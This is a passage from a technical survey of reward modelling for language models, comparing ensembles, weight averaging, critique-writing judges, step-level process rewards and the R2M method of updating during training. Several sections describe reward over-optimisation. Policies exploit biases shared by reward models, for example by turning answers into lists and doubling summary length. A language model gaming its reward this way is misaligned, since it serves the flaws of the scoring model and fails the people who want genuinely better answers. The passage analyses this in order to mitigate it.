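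Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and five small proxies. They swapped 25% of the training labels to imitate human error, then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. All three rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single proxy. The gold reward never fell with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but plain averaging still over-optimised. With PPO, these two rules also needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to avoid over-optimisation. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced its gold reward.

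The five proxies differed only in their fine-tuning, and the labels came from another reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got less encouraging results. For summaries, responses picked with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one of five with different pretraining reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data, so all three figures may be somewhat high.

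Ensembles fail when all their members share the same error. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the dialogue policy's answers were lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were. Summaries doubled in length. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so no way of combining the scores would have revealed the problem.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

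$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the optimal one for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share. The members are likely to share errors that come from the preference data, such as a bias toward long answers.

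An ensemble of five also takes about five times the computation to score a response, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles built with LoRA need extra memory and compute. The only direct comparison with a hybrid is in GRM's experiments, where the ensemble did worse than the hybrid mainly on HHH-Alignment.

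Weight averaging removes the cost of running several models. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights to get a single network. If the models differed only in a linear reward head, this would be exactly the same as averaging their scores, because

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^{\top} h = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big)^{\top} h.$$

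When the layers underneath differ too, averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough that averaging their weights also produces a good model. Ramé and colleagues report that, in an experiment on summaries, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The developer still has to train all the models, and they must share their pretraining, which rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

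### Writing a critique before judging

Unlike a reward head, a generative reward model can write out its reasoning, such as a check of each claim, before it gives a verdict. This should help most with responses that need careful checking.

Results on JudgeBench fit this expectation. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify the correct answer to a difficult question. The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models in the previous table.

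| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs added back | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 |

The reasoning model does much better on logic puzzles and code, but the scalar models do better on knowledge, where longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

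Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts, but a model can reach a correct verdict with a bad argument. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, propose using the written human feedback in HelpSteer3 as a remedy. Their model earns 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if its critique also matches the human annotator's.

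Another language model decides whether two critiques match by extracting the core arguments from each and computing an F1 score for their overlap, which must exceed 0.5. If the human made two points and the model made three, with one in common, the F1 score is 0.4 and there is no bonus. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, this test was right 86% of the time, compared with 49% for asking the same language model directly whether a critique was sound.

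Wang and colleagues train an additional scalar model on HelpSteer3 to predict the reward, including the bonus, and use it for those of their 164,000 pairs that have no human critiques. They keep updating this model during training because the critiques change as the judge learns. A version they trained once and then froze became steadily less accurate.

The bonus improves accuracy modestly. Over seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with it averages 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for one trained on verdicts alone. (The published average of 64.8% doesn't match the seven scores beside it.) The difference was larger when the two judges were used to train a policy. Averaged over four language models acting as evaluators, the policy trained with the critique-based judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. The shorter answers are a good sign, since a judge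 trained to identify real faults should be less likely to reward padding.

Scalar models were still better at small sizes. The older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 68.7% on the same tests, five points more than the 7-billion-parameter judge. At 32 billion parameters, the critique-based judge reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. The comparison doesn't include Skywork-Reward-V2.

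Comparing critiques lengthened each training step by 26% for the smaller judge and 17% for the larger one. Using the trained judge adds even more computation, because it has to write a critique for every comparison, while a reward head needs only one run of the network per response. Wang and colleagues had to hold a tournament among the responses to each prompt to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards.

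They didn't test a hybrid objective. The closest comparison is GRAM's, where a generative model that predicts only a letter scored higher on RewardBench than a scalar model trained with GRM's text loss. *Joint Reward Modeling* suggests a compromise in which the model learns from critiques during training but scores with a reward head.

### Labels on individual steps

If the trouble is that a preference label doesn't locate the mistake, the obvious solution is to ask for its location. A process reward model trains on solutions in which every step has its own label. With $c_i = 1$ for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $t_i$ for the position where step $i$ ends, a typical loss is

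$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ c_i \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{1:t_i})\big) + (1-c_i) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r(x, y_{1:t_i}))\big) \Big].$$

This constrains the score of each prefix that ends with a complete step. It also fixes the zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, because a score of 0 means the step is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Step labels contain more information than a single label for the whole solution. In a ten-step solution, the first error can be in any step or there may be none, so step labels distinguish 11 possibilities. Identifying which one holds gives up to about 3.5 bits, compared with at most one bit from a correct-or-incorrect label for the whole solution.

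Labels for each step of a solution are expensive because an annotator must follow every step, which requires an expert when the mathematics is hard. A program can estimate the labels instead by having a language model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often the final answer is right. With ten steps and eight attempts at each, this takes 80 extra completions per solution. These labels are noisy, since a completion may correct an earlier mistake, or fail on a hard problem even though every step so far was right.

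Step labels have the clearest direct advantage over a hybrid. The best models trained on them scored far above TCRM on ProcessBench, though another scored below it. But the method requires a task that divides into steps with clear standards of correctness, and many of the requests for which developers need a learned reward, such as writing a letter of condolence, don't.

### Updating the reward model during training

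A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Meta dealt with this by collecting new human comparisons every week. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning without new labels.

R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's own hidden states. An attention layer uses the reward model's last hidden state to select information from the policy's hidden states across the whole response. The reward head scores a weighted average of the attention layer's output and the reward model's original hidden state. The original state's weight starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a fixed minimum, so the policy's hidden states gain influence during training.

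After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It trains the attention layer and the reward head on

$$0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRE}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log p_j,$$

where the $p_j$ are probabilities computed from the scores of all $K$ responses after rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second term is an entropy, which is low when one response stands out. Huang and colleagues add it to widen the gaps between scores that have become nearly equal. But the rescaling removes the size of the gaps. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give exactly the same entropy as 2, 1 and 0, so this term rewards a group in which one score stands apart from the others, not larger gaps as such.

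The main experiments trained a Llama 3 8B policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table shows the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. The starting policy's win rate was 22.9%.

| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 |
| Trained further on UltraFeedback beforehand, then frozen | 30.5 |
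| Only the reward head updated | 31.0 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 |
| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

The controls are well chosen. Updating the head alone adds 2.6 points, and the full method adds another 3.5, so the policy's hidden states seem to contain useful information. Responses were also shorter than with the frozen model, so R2M is less likely to have been rewarding length. The plotted training runs started from Skywork-Reward-V2, whose training data was very carefully curated, so updating may help even a reward model trained on such data.

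The source of the improvement is less clear. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, although the only new labels came from its own scores. If it consistently overrates long or confident responses, it will label them as chosen, and the update will reinforce the error. Huang and colleagues also cite the policy's higher rewards and larger KL divergence as signs of effective training, but over-optimisation would also raise both. They don't track a gold reward, which would distinguish effective training from over-optimisation.

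R2M freezes the large transformer inside the reward model, and the R2M paper reports that the method needs little extra memory or time. It requires access to the policy's hidden states, so it wouldn't work with a policy available only through a web service. The paper does not compare R2M with a hybrid objective.

### Which losses current recipes use

The published recipes from 2025 and 2026 use a mixture of objectives.

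| Reward model | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Score | Bradley-Terry |
| CodeScaler | Score | Bradley-Terry |
| R2M | Score | Bradley-Terry, plus an entropy term on groups of scores |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Written evaluation | A pairwise loss similar to Bradley-Terry |
| Wang and colleagues' judge | Critique and verdict | Reinforcement learning on verdicts and critiques |

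None of these five detailed recipes adds a policy loss. But five is a small sample, and many companies don't publish their recipes, so some could be using a policy loss.

Its absence also doesn't show that developers tried it and found it useless. Liu and colleagues at Skywork say they chose the Bradley-Terry model mainly for simplicity and to keep their results comparable with other open work. They do argue that new losses haven't helped consistently, citing the original Skywork model based on Gemma 2 27B, which still has a higher average (71.2) than later variants with modified losses (71.0 and 65.0 for two of them). They limit this claim to that one family of models, and it is little evidence of how a policy loss would perform when trained on data as clean as theirs.
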